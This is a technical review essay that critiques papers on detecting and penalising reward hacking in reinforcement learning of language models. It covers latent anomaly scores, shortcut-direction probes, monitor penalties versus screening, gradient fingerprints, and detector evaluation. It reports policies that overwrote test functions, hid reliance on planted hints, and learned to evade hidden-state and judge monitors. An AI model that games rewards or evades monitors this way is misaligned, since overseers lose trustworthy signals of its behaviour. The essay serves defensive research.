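Even random rewards could produce good alignment with enough training. A dialogue batch has 96 prompts with 8 rollouts each. The displacements within a prompt span at most 7 dimensions, so those in the batch span at most 96 × 7 = 672. The hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 dimensions. If the hidden states are in general position, some direction in the hidden space ranks every prompt's rollouts by reward, whatever the rewards are. The same holds in mathematics, where the displacements span at most 1,440 dimensions. Fifty training steps may be too few to find such a direction. Repeating the training with shuffled rewards would measure how much alignment the procedure produces by itself.

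Accuracy on held-out pairs is better evidence, because the projector hasn't trained on them. Median held-out accuracy was above 85% in dialogue and above 97% in mathematics, and it barely changed when Zhou and colleagues varied the projector's depth from two layers to five. They conclude that the projector captures an intrinsic signal of improvement.

The paper doesn't state whether the held-out pairs come from different prompts than the training pairs. If they come from the same prompts, the test is much easier and the evidence is weaker. Suppose the training pairs rank rollout A above B and B above C, and the held-out pair is A and C. The raw displacement from C to A is the sum of the displacements from C to B and from B to A, so a linear classifier that ranks both training pairs correctly must also rank the held-out pair correctly.

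An accuracy of 97% on new problems may partly reflect the projector's ability to recognise unfinished responses. A response cut off at the token cap usually has no final answer and earns no reward, so the projector could do well on pairs containing one without judging whether an answer is correct. If the accuracy doesn't depend on this cue, it would be remarkable, because the projector could tell right answers from wrong ones almost every time without seeing the reference answer.

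GeoAlign also scores the same pairs that the projector trains on, including those with wrong rewards. With enough training, the projector would align the wrong pairs too, and their directions would no longer deviate from the consensus. The method therefore relies on the projector learning the common pattern before it memorises the exceptions. In effect, GDI measures how badly a briefly trained classifier of reward order fits a rollout's pairs. This would be literally true with $d' = 1$, because every projected direction would be +1 or −1, every deviation would be 0 or 2, and GDI would be twice the number of a rollout's pairs that disagree with the consensus.

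### The gain appears at one value of α

Zhou and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ for each task on the smaller model.

| α, mathematics | Average accuracy | α, dialogue | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39.88 | 0.05 | 0.0838 |
| 0.03 | 39.53 | 0.07 | 0.0841 |
| **0.05** | **40.44** | 0.10 | 0.0840 |
| 0.07 | 39.82 | **0.12** | **0.0848** |
| 0.10 | 39.93 | 0.15 | 0.0839 |
| Plain GRPO | 39.81 | Plain GRPO | 0.0839 |

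In both tasks, the scores at the other four values of $\alpha$ average almost exactly the same as plain GRPO's. The scores at the chosen values match the main results, so Zhou and colleagues appear to have picked $\alpha$ on the same evaluations they use to report the gain.

They argue that the best $\alpha$ depends on how noisy the rewards are, and that noisier dialogue rewards need more flagging. Above the best value, they suggest, GeoAlign enforces the consensus too strictly and starts to suppress valid but unusual solutions. This explains why there is a peak, but not why it is so narrow. In the same batch, a higher $\alpha$ flags every rollout that a lower one does, plus a few more. If dialogue scores were normally distributed, $\alpha$ values of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 would flag about 12, 15 and 20 of 768 rollouts. It is hard to see why three more flags per batch would produce the whole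 gain and another five would remove it.

The peak is also hard to explain as luck in picking the best of five similar runs. The other four dialogue scores lie within 0.0003 of one another, and the chosen one is 0.0007 above the highest of them. Three full runs at each of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 would show whether the peak is real.

### Summing or averaging the deviations

Zhou and colleagues also tried dividing each rollout's GDI by its number of pairs. Averaging removed the benefit in both tasks, with scores of 39.48 in mathematics and 0.0837 in dialogue, both slightly below plain GRPO. They argue that the sum captures how often a rollout disrupts the consensus, and that averaging dilutes this information.

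In mathematics, averaging removes the effect of pair counts. The result is no better than plain GRPO, as would be expected if the benefit came from those counts rather than from direction. The 0.96-point drop is not much larger than the possible sampling error, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The paper's explanation doesn't fit dialogue unless rewards often tie. With eight untied rollouts, each belongs to seven pairs, so averaging divides every score by 7 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Whether averaging changes which rollouts are flagged depends on the width $b$ of the bell curves in the density estimate, which the paper doesn't state.

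Some software, such as SciPy, sets the width in proportion to the spread of the scores. SciPy's default rule chooses the proportion from the number of scores. Dividing the scores by 7 then divides the width by 7 and multiplies the density by 7 everywhere, including at its peak. In that case, the sum and the average would flag the same rollouts, and the 0.0011 difference between them would be variation between runs. That variation would exceed the 0.0009 gain over plain GRPO.

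Other software uses a fixed width, such as the default of 1.0 in scikit-learn's *sklearn.neighbors.KernelDensity*. Averaged scores all lie between 0 and 2, so no two are more than two of these widths apart. A bell curve two widths from its centre still has $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of its peak height. The density at any score is therefore at least 13.5% of the maximum, and a threshold of 0.05 or 0.12 would flag nothing. The averaged version would then be identical to plain GRPO, which would fit its results.

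A fixed width is the more likely explanation, because the runs with other values of $\alpha$ differ only slightly, which suggests that final dialogue scores don't usually vary by 0.0011. Either way, the dialogue comparison doesn't support the claim that summing captures how often a rollout disrupts. Anyone who reuses GeoAlign should check the width before choosing $\alpha$, because with a fixed width the same $\alpha$ flags a different share of rollouts when the scale of the scores changes, for example after a change in the number of rollouts per prompt.

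## What to do with a flagged rollout

A flag has no effect on training until the trainer acts on it. The trainer can replace the rollout, set its advantage to zero, drop it, reduce its reward, ask a person to look at it, or stop the run.

### Replacing, zero-weighting and dropping

Suppose two of eight rollouts for one prompt earn a reward of 1, the other six earn 0, and the detector flags one of the two successes as a fluke. Because GRPO normalises rewards within the group, removing or changing that reward alters the advantages of the other seven rollouts. Setting the flagged rollout's advantage to zero after normalisation leaves the other seven unchanged.

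| Response to the flag | Mean | Standard deviation | Other success | Flagged rollout | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.433 | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Zero-weight | 0.250 | 0.433 | 1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Drop | 0.143 | 0.350 | 2.45 | gone | −0.41 |
| Replace with the other success | 0.250 | 0.433 | 1.73, counted twice | gone | −0.58 |
| Replace with a failure | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | gone | −0.38, one counted twice |
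| Subtract 1 from its reward | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

GRPO's advantages normally sum to zero within a group, but with zero-weighting they sum to −1.73 here, so the update mostly discourages what the policy wrote.

GeoAlign replaces a flagged rollout with a copy of an unflagged rollout for the same prompt. Half the time it copies the one with the highest reward, and otherwise it picks another unflagged one at random. We assume in the table that training computes the advantages after this replacement, as the order of steps in GeoAlign's algorithm implies.

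If the flagged rollout is the only success in a group of eight, dropping or replacing it leaves only identical rewards, so the prompt provides no training signal. Zero-weighting it still pushes down all seven failures. This case matters for GeoAlign because its score tends to flag lone successes on hard problems.

Zhou and colleagues compared the three responses on Qwen3-1.7B. The dialogue column gives the gain in the reward model's score over the SFT model.

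| Response | Mathematics | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 40.44 | +0.0333 |
| Zero-weight | 40.00 | +0.0325 |
| Plain GRPO | 39.81 | +0.0324 |
| Drop | 39.42 | +0.0312 |

If full runs vary as much as GeoAlign's three-seed runs did at step 100, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.31 points in mathematics and 0.0008 in dialogue. Replacement's lead over zero-weighting is 0.44 points in mathematics and 0.0008 in dialogue, which could easily be chance. Its lead over dropping is about three standard deviations in mathematics and two and a half in dialogue, so that part of the ranking is more believable.

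The comparison is also biased towards replacement, because replacement's score comes from its best value of $\alpha$. At the other four values, replacement averaged 39.79 in mathematics, below the 40.00 for zero-weighting.

Zhou and colleagues say that dropping does worst because it shrinks the group, which disturbs the normalisation. But replacement also disturbs it whenever the copy has a different reward from the rollout it replaces. In the example, copying a failure moves the mean further than dropping does. Replacement may also do better because half the copies are of the best remaining rollout, which gives high-reward responses more weight. Applying the same replacement rule to randomly chosen rollouts would test this.

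The reverse approach, training on extra copies of the flagged rollouts, gave a mathematics accuracy of 39.71, compared with 39.81 for plain GRPO, and a dialogue score of 0.0834, compared with 0.0839. If the flagged rollouts were seriously harming training, extra copies should have lowered the scores more than this.

### Subtracting the distance from the reward

InfoRM's penalty needs no flag. Miao and colleagues subtract each response's Mahalanobis distance from the SFT responses, $M(x)$, from its reward, and train the policy to maximise the average of

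$$r(x) - \gamma\, M(x)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a latent space of 128 dimensions, a typical SFT response lies about 11.3 from the mean. With $\gamma = 0.1$, such a response loses 1.13. A hacked response at a distance of 30 loses 3, so it has to earn 1.87 more reward than the typical one to be worth producing.

The penalty requires no threshold, but it applies to every response. It is lowest at the SFT mean, where almost no SFT response lies, so it also pushes the policy toward responses that are closer to that mean than the SFT model's own.

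The usual alternative, a KL penalty on token probabilities, penalises new wording even when the content is just as good. The latent penalty applies only to changes that show up in the output of InfoRM's encoder. Miao and colleagues argue that this leaves the policy more room to improve.

They also claim that their penalty is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which trains against the worst reward function that is still plausible given the data. Suppose the reward is linear in the latent vector, $r(x) = \theta^\top h(x)$, and the true weights lie within a region around the estimate $\hat\theta$. The lowest reward that any weights in the region assign to a response is

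$$\min_{(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top \Sigma_p (\theta - \hat\theta)\, \le\, B} \theta^\top h = \hat\theta^\top h - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma_p^{-1} h}$$

Here $\Sigma_p$ sums the outer products of the differences between preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. If $\Sigma_p$ is proportional to the covariance of the SFT responses, and their mean is zero, the last term is a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. Intuitively, preference data provide little information about the reward in directions where responses hardly vary, so a pessimistic estimate discounts high rewards there.

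The proof needs assumptions that the experiments don't meet. It assumes a linear decoder, but InfoRM's is nonlinear. It also treats the preference data as independent samples from the SFT model, but Miao and colleagues trained their SFT models on ShareGPT conversations and took the preference pairs from Anthropic's datasets. The two responses in a pair aren't independent either, because they answer the same prompt. Subtracting one from the other removes variation between prompts, which the SFT covariance includes. The result is better read as a motivation for the penalty than as a guarantee.

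The empirical case is stronger. On Llama2-7B, GPT-4 compared the policy trained with the penalty against policies trained on the same reward model without it or with a KL penalty instead. Some of the comparisons were ties.

| Test set | Against InfoRM alone, win / lose | Against InfoRM with KL penalty, win / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2% / 24.2% | 57.0% / 13.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | 28.6% / 27.6% | 40.6% / 18.6% |
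| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2% / 16.3% | 30.0% / 24.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3% / 18.1% | 31.5% / 27.3% |

The latent penalty's gain over no penalty comes almost entirely from the two harmlessness sets, where InfoRM's policies had shown some residual hacking, while its gain over a KL penalty comes mostly from the two helpfulness sets. The latent penalty therefore seems to protect against hacking about as well as a KL penalty, with less loss of helpfulness. When Miao and colleagues trained with twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, which makes hacking rarer, the margin over InfoRM alone on Anthropic-Harmless fell from 22.9 points to 8.7. One would expect this drop if the penalty works by suppressing hacks.

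### Stopping the run

Miao and colleagues also propose using MOP, the share of responses that their test flags as outliers, to decide when to stop training. A trainer could stop when MOP rises sharply and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

A modest sample is enough to detect such a rise. If MOP is normally 1%, a check of 500 responses should contain about five outliers, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Fifteen outliers would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number. The test's p-values are probably not calibrated, so the normal level should be measured early in training rather than assumed to be the nominal 1%.

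Stopping the training run loses whatever the policy would still have learned without hacking the reward, and it leaves the flaw in the reward. A second run with the same reward will probably lead to the same hack.

### Penalising a shortcut direction

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, applied a penalty to code-writing policies. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems, rewarding code with 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The policies could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although nothing in the prompt told them to.

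In many rollouts from the first ten or so steps, the policies tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success, and from about step 25 they began rewriting the tests again, this time successfully. This pattern appeared in all five random seeds for both models.

To detect the hacking, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about situations unrelated to programming. In one pair, the first sentence plans to close support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the second plans to fix the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in hidden states over 60 pairs, using layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model:

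$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

A rollout's score is its hidden state's projection onto this direction, $h^\top d$. The score separated hacking from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.970, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. The method needed no examples of the hack itself. Wu and Tang say the penalty uses the hidden state at the prompt's last token. That state is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so the score presumably comes from the response.

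Their method, Advantage Modification, standardises the score within each group to get $z$ and lowers the reward of rollouts with positive $z$ before GRPO computes the advantages. There are two versions:

$$r' = r - \alpha \max(z, 0) \qquad\text{or}\qquad r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)\ \text{ if } z > 0$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The main experiments used $\alpha = 2$. The last row below shows policies that never had access to the tests during training. Wu and Tang measured hacking with access to the tests, and problems solved without it.

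| Training | Phi-4-mini, hacks | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacks | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the direction during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Subtractive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
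| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative penalty based on the hidden-state score did best, but a general-purpose judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, clearly beat a subtractive penalty based on the same score. The form of the penalty therefore mattered more than whether the signal came from hidden states.

This may be because a subtractive penalty can leave a hack with more reward than an honest failure. If half of a group hacks and the scores separate perfectly, each hack has $z = 1$. The subtractive penalty cuts its reward from 3.5 to 1.5, still three times the 0.5 for an honest failure that compiles. In the multiplicative version, $\sigma(z)$ is above 0.5 for any positive $z$, so with $\alpha = 2$ the reward becomes negative, in this case −1.62. With $\alpha = 1$ it would be 0.94, still more than the honest failure earns. On Phi-4-mini, the hacking rate was 84.0%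 at $\alpha = 1$ and 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$.

At this setting, the multiplicative version turns every above-average rollout's positive reward negative, although Wu and Tang describe it as a discount. Every group with any variation has above-average rollouts, even if it contains no hacks. When Phi-4-mini had no access to the tests, the penalty did surprisingly little harm. The policy solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it. This may be because the penalty hit correct and incorrect solutions about equally often, which would still leave correct ones with higher rewards on average.

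False flags on correct solutions could still encourage hacking. In a separate experiment, Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, and the policies switched to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. A detector that makes the trainer drop many correct solutions would have a similar effect.

They also note that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening on hidden states. If the flaw in the reward is known and fixable, fixing it is the better response.

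### Penalties compared with screening

Wu and Tang cite a concurrent benchmark that compared penalizing flagged rollouts with screening, which leaves them out of the update. Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems with a similar loophole. Without intervention, it hacked about 79% of the time.

With a perfect monitor, penalties brought hacking to about 0%, and screening brought it to 0.9%. Hacking gradually increased under screening because screening only withholds the reward for a hack. Failed attempts stayed in the training data unpenalised and became more common. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run.

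Monitor mistakes hurt coding performance more with penalties than with screening. At equal monitor accuracy, coding performance was about 2.3 percentage points higher with screening (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). When the monitor wrongly flags a good rollout, screening discards it, while a penalty trains the policy to avoid whatever that rollout did.

The same arithmetic as in Advantage Modification applies to the one penalty run that failed. Its monitor was right 90% of the time, and the penalty cut a caught hack's reward from 3.5 to 0.5. A hack's average reward was therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. A penalty of 4 instead of 3 would have lowered that average to −0.1, but it would also have penalized falsely flagged rollouts more.

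Penalties based on a linear classifier of hidden states eliminated hacking in every run, even though the classifier was right only about 80% of the time during training. Accuracy counts false alarms and misses equally, but hacking is rewarded mainly when the classifier misses it. The result would make sense if most of the classifier's errors were false alarms. The classifier may also have been detecting something that precedes a hack.

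### Constraining the update instead

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, leave the rollouts alone and restrict how the weights can change. They first train the model briefly on clean, supervised examples and find the $K$ main output directions of the resulting change in each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning, they project each gradient $G$ onto those directions:

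$$G' = U \Lambda U^\top G$$

The columns of $U$ are the trusted directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ weights each by its share of the clean change.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics prompts that contained an exploitable shortcut, and measured the true reward without the shortcut. Under ordinary training, the true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. With ten trusted directions, it peaked at 0.541 and was still 0.510 after two passes.

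However, the method may only delay hacking. With five or ten directions, the policy avoided the shortcut until about step 200. The batch settings imply about 95 steps per pass, so the two-pass results come from just before the policy began using the shortcut. With one direction, hacking did not take over within 400 steps, but the true reward also stayed almost flat. This is a preliminary study of one model. The approach gives the policy no monitor to evade, but it assumes that honest improvement lies in the same directions as the clean examples.

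### Sending rollouts to a reviewer

Reviewing the 88 flags per step from the earlier example at two minutes each would take 528 hours over a 180-step run.

Checking a small sample of flags takes much less work than checking them all, and is still useful. If 12 of every 88 flags are correct, checking 50 flags estimates that share with a standard error of about five percentage points. More importantly, a reviewer who recognises a new hack can have the reward fixed, which removes the cause of the hack for all later rollouts.

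### When the policy trains against the score

If people read an anomaly score but don't use it in training, nothing in training favours rollouts with lower scores. Once the score affects the update, training can reward the policy either for giving up the bad behaviour or for continuing it in a form that scores lower, and the objective does not distinguish between the two.

A penalty creates this pressure directly, because even a slightly lower score earns a higher reward. Dropping, replacing and zero-weighting create it indirectly, because training still reinforces the hacks that the detector misses. Suppose two hacks are equally common and earn the same reward, and the detector catches 95% of one and 20% of the other, for a recall of 57.5%. If training reinforces the second hack until it makes up 90% of all hacks, recall falls to 27.5% even though the detector hasn't changed. Early stopping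 creates much less pressure, since the score affects only which checkpoint the trainer keeps, but the pressure grows if someone repeats the run with different settings until MOP looks good.

The intervention benchmark showed signs that policies learned to evade the monitor. In runs where hacking took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In the other runs it fell slightly or rose. There were too few runs to rule out ordinary drift in the policy's outputs as the cause, but examples from the failed runs also suggested that policies were evading both the hidden-state classifier and the language model judge. Earlier experiments had shown that policies can learn to evade hidden-state classifiers and monitors that read written reasoning.

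Wu and Tang tried to limit the problem by penalising only scores above the group's average, so lowering a rollout's score below that average earns no extra reward. A hacking rollout with an above-average score can still earn more reward if its score falls. They also found that reinforcement learning hardly changed the shortcut direction, which kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. But they tested this on models trained without the penalty, and that training didn't reward changes in how the models represent shortcuts.

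Monitoring with a second model that training doesn't use, a precaution suggested for InfoRM, makes sense for any detector. If the first detector's scores fall during training while the second's stay high, the policy has probably learned to lower the first score without changing its behaviour.

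## Testing a detector against error rates, controls and simpler methods

### Base rates

Suppose 1% of 10,000 rollouts are hacks, and a detector finds 90% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 hacks and 495 of the 9,900 normal rollouts. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is 90/585, or about 15%. If a share $\pi$ of rollouts are hacks, the recall is $R$ and the false positive rate is $F$, then

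$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the detector could make only 10 false flags. That is a false positive rate of 10/9,900, or about 0.1%, roughly fifty times lower.

This difference is hard to see in AUROC, which compares one anomaly with one normal example at a time and so doesn't depend on the base rate. If the scores of hacks and normal rollouts follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC is 0.981 for the detector with the 5% rate and 0.999 for the one with the 0.1% rate. The first detector would have 95% precision if half of all rollouts were hacks. At a base rate of 1%, a stricter threshold could bring its precision to 90%, but it would then find only about a third of the hacks.

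Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, used hidden-state scores to predict whether an agent's next action would be undesirable in general or an explicit exploit. On agents built from a Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.565 for undesirable actions and 0.769 for exploits. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.549 for undesirable actions and 0.134 for exploits. A random ranking would score the base rate, which was 0.53 for undesirable actions and 0.025 for exploits, so the exploit score was far better than chance. But flagging the 20% of steps with the highest risk scores would catch 68% of the exploits and produce almost 11 false flags for each correct one. A useful test therefore reports the base rate and the recall at a low false positive rate along with the AUROC.

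Small false positive rates take many examples to measure. A detector that makes no false flags on 3,000 normal rollouts has only been shown, with 95% confidence, to have a false positive rate below 0.1%. Recall is harder to measure because the missed hacks are among the unflagged rollouts. In the example, a reviewer can find the precision by checking the 585 flags, but a random sample of 500 of the 9,415 unflagged rollouts would contain, on average, about half of one of the ten missed hacks. Adding known hacks to the test set makes recall measurable, as long as the tester then uses the formula to compute precision at the real base rate.

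Low precision matters less in training than in human review. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B against several monitors. They recommend a low threshold, which gives high recall but many false positives. Penalties from low-recall monitors didn't stop their policies from hacking. A detector with 15% precision might therefore be useful in training.

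### Controls and what they rule out

A detector can score well, or improve training, for reasons unrelated to recognising anomalies. Each control below tests for one of these reasons.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Flag the same number of rollouts at random | Any change of that size to the batch would have helped |
| Score by length or reward alone | The detector is an indirect measure of something simpler |
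| Use the unprojected hidden state | The projector adds nothing |
| Use a random projection of equal size | Having fewer dimensions helps, whatever the projector learned |
| Make the labels independently of the detector | The detector and the labels share the same blind spots |
| Repeat with several seeds | The result was luck |
| Recheck the threshold as the policy changes | The error rates held only at the start of training |

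In the example, 585 random flags would include about six hacks, compared with the detector's 90. A random control is even more important for interventions, because replacing or removing rollouts can change training even when they are chosen at random. Wang and colleagues included a random control when they used GRIFT, their gradient-fingerprint detector, to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new responses, kept those with correct final answers, and fine-tuned the policy on a subset. The table gives the resulting accuracy on mathematics and code, using a test that excludes answers that depend on the loophole. TRACE is a detector that cuts the written reasoning short to check how early the policy can give the rewarded answer.

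| Subset used for fine-tuning | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Random | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

Random selection gained 1.5 points in mathematics, compared with 6.6 for GRIFT, and 2.7 points in logic, compared with 7.9 for GRIFT. On code, random selection made the policy worse, so the extra fine-tuning alone can't explain GRIFT's gain there. GRIFT's lead over TRACE is less certain, since in logic it amounts to about seven of the 230 questions.

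Reward alone can produce a high AUROC. If every hack earns a reward of 1 and 30% of normal rollouts do too, ranking rollouts by reward gives an AUROC of 0.85 without using any information about how the rollouts earned it. Comparing hacks only with normal rollouts that earned the same reward removes this advantage. For GeoAlign, the equivalent control would be to flag rollouts by their number of pairs, but Zhou and colleagues don't report this control.

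Wang and colleagues compared the average lengths of hacks and other responses. On mathematics, hacks were longer at step 5, averaging 1,538 characters to the other responses' 1,461, but shorter at step 10, averaging 1,417 to 1,496. Length is therefore unlikely to explain GRIFT's results, though groups with similar averages can have different spreads. The AUROC of length alone would be a better control.

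Errors in the labels distort a detector's measured error rates. GPT-4 labelled the hacks for InfoRM, so any hack it missed would count as normal. Wang and colleagues used a counterfactual test for mathematics and code. They put the correct answer in each prompt as a disguised hint, then replaced it with an incorrect one. They labelled a response non-hacking if the policy was right with both hints, and a hack if it was right only with the correct hint. This test relies on behaviour rather than a reading of the text, but the tester has to know the loophole. It can also mislabel honest responses. If a policy solves a problem honestly 70% of the time and the second attempt is a fresh sample, 30% of its honest successes will be labelled hacks unless the tester repeats the attempt.

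An intervention tested on only a few seeds can look reliable by chance. If it prevents hacking in three runs out of three, its true success rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. With ten out of ten, the lower limit is 74%. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment with ten seeds. In the intervention benchmark that Wu and Tang cite, penalties from a hidden-state classifier had eliminated hacking in every run. When Wong and colleagues penalised rollouts using a probe trained on other kinds of data, hacking persisted in most runs. The training data may explain the disagreement, because a probe trained on hacks from their own environment did suppress hacking.

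A threshold that was right at the start of training can become wrong even if the detector doesn't change. Suppose the threshold gives a false positive rate of 5% and the scores follow a normal distribution. If training raises the scores of non-hacks by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate rises to about 13%. If it lowers the scores of hacks by the same amount, recall falls from 90% to 78%. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. They also simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors with equal or higher initial accuracy. Unlike random errors, a real monitor's errors have patterns that the policy can exploit.

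### Sparse-autoencoder features during generation

Wilhelm and colleagues built a monitor from sparse-autoencoder features. It needs labelled examples of hacking, but it can score a response while the model is still writing it. They trained its classifiers only on versions of each model fine-tuned entirely on hacking data or entirely on ordinary data, but also tested it on versions fine-tuned on mixtures of the two. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers were hacks.

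The paper reports F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. These are the results when the models answered without written reasoning.

| Share of hacking data in fine-tuning | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

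The paper doesn't report the share of hacks in each test, so it is hard to tell from these scores how well the monitor separates hacks from normal answers. If a share $p$ of the answers are hacks, flagging every answer gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.90 when $p$ is 82%. A score of 0.903 could be excellent or no better than flagging everything. The perfect scores in the top row are also odd. If GPT-4o found no hacks there, an F1 for hacks would be undefined, so these scores probably follow a convention for undefined values or treat normal answers as the positive class. Several values recur exactly, such as 0.868 and 0.903 for Falcon, which suggests a small test set.

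The monitor gave higher average scores to models fine-tuned on more hacking data, including the unseen mixtures. This is some evidence that it generalises, although the scores may partly reflect the fine-tuning itself. The paper does not compare the monitor with the same classifier on plain hidden states, which would help show whether the autoencoder is useful. This comparison matters because sparse-autoencoder features had done no better than plain hidden states on the quirky models.

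### Hacks that a program can verify

A few lines of code can detect some hacks from the text alone. Suppose a faulty grader accepts a wrong number that appears in the prompt, and the policy learns to copy it. Comparing the answer with that number catches every copy, so a linear probe (a linear classifier on the hidden state) can't do better, even if its AUROC is close to 1. A policy that overwrites the function that runs its tests has to define that function in its code, where a simple search can find it. On tasks like these, linear probes add little, and comparing a probe only with chance makes it look more useful than it is.

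Reinforcement learning may also favour hacks that are easy to verify. It can reinforce a hack only if the policy sometimes produces it, and a policy is much more likely to copy a number by chance than to write a false derivation that leads to that number. Once copying earns full reward, disguising it earns nothing more. If the developers then block copying, honest work may be the easiest remaining way to earn the reward.

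But some hacks are disguised. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, policies used a hidden hint while writing a plausible solution that never mentioned it. String comparison doesn't help there because the hint is the correct answer, so honest and dishonest solutions both match it. Changing the hint distinguishes them, but this requires generating another solution and knowing where the hint is. Hidden states are more useful when nobody knows the loophole, or when a reward model assigns the reward and there is no correct answer to check.

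### Gradient fingerprints

GRIFT uses the gradient that training the model to write a response would produce. The idea is that two responses can read alike but depend on different parts of the model, so training on them would change its weights differently.

Wang and colleagues first choose the five layers whose hidden states differ most from those of the layer before. They attach a small set of trainable weights $\phi$ to those layers and compute the gradient of the response's negative log-probability with respect to $\phi$. A fixed random matrix $R$ reduces this gradient to $k = 1{,}024$ dimensions, and dividing by the length leaves only its direction:

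$$g = \nabla_\phi\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big], \qquad z = \frac{Rg}{\lVert Rg\rVert}$$

They divide the resulting vectors, or fingerprints, into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres and recomputes the centres until they settle. A language model, standing in for an expert, reads the 16 responses nearest each centre, and the cluster with more apparently honest ones becomes the non-hacking cluster. If $d^+$ and $d^-$ are a response's squared distances from the centres of the non-hacking and hacking clusters, its score is

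$$s = \frac{e^{-d^-}}{e^{-d^+} + e^{-d^-}}$$

The table shows F1 on mathematics, with hidden states taken from the same five layers.

| Training step | GRIFT | Clusters of hidden states | Clusters of text embeddings | Linear classifier on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

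Gradients did better than hidden states until hacks became dominant. By step 20, 92% of responses were hacks, and k-means tends to split data more evenly than 92% to 8%. GeoAlign has a related weakness, since it also depends on the majority of the batch.

Two-cluster k-means, like a linear classifier, separates examples with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could use the same boundary that gave hidden-state clusters an F1 of 0.65. Wang and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier can't detect the hacking, but their classifier's failure must come from how they trained it, perhaps with too few examples for the number of dimensions, so it should not count against hidden states.

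The cluster labels are only approximate. On code at step 150, the language model judged every response it read from the non-hacking cluster to be honest, but only about 55% of that cluster passed the counterfactual test, compared with 8.5% of the hacking cluster. The method therefore labeled each cluster correctly overall, but nearly half of the non-hacking cluster may have been hacks. Repeating the clustering with four seeds hardly changed these percentages.

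The logic results are also hard to interpret because F1 depends on which class is positive, and Wang and colleagues don't say which they used. GRIFT scored 0.83 on logic at step 5, and 226 of the 258 responses whose lengths they report for that step were hacks. With that mix, calling every response a hack would score 0.93 if hacks are the positive class. If honest responses are the positive class, calling every response honest would score only 0.22, and 0.83 would be impressive.

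GRIFT needs a backward pass for every response, though not through all the weights. Wang and colleagues report an average runtime of 2.8 minutes per sample. At that rate, a batch of 1,536 rollouts would take 72 hours on the same hardware. But 2.8 minutes seems far too long for one backward pass through a few small adapters, so the figure may refer to a whole set of samples. A distance in latent space still takes much less compute than GRIFT, because the policy or reward model has already computed the hidden state.

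### Influence on trusted examples

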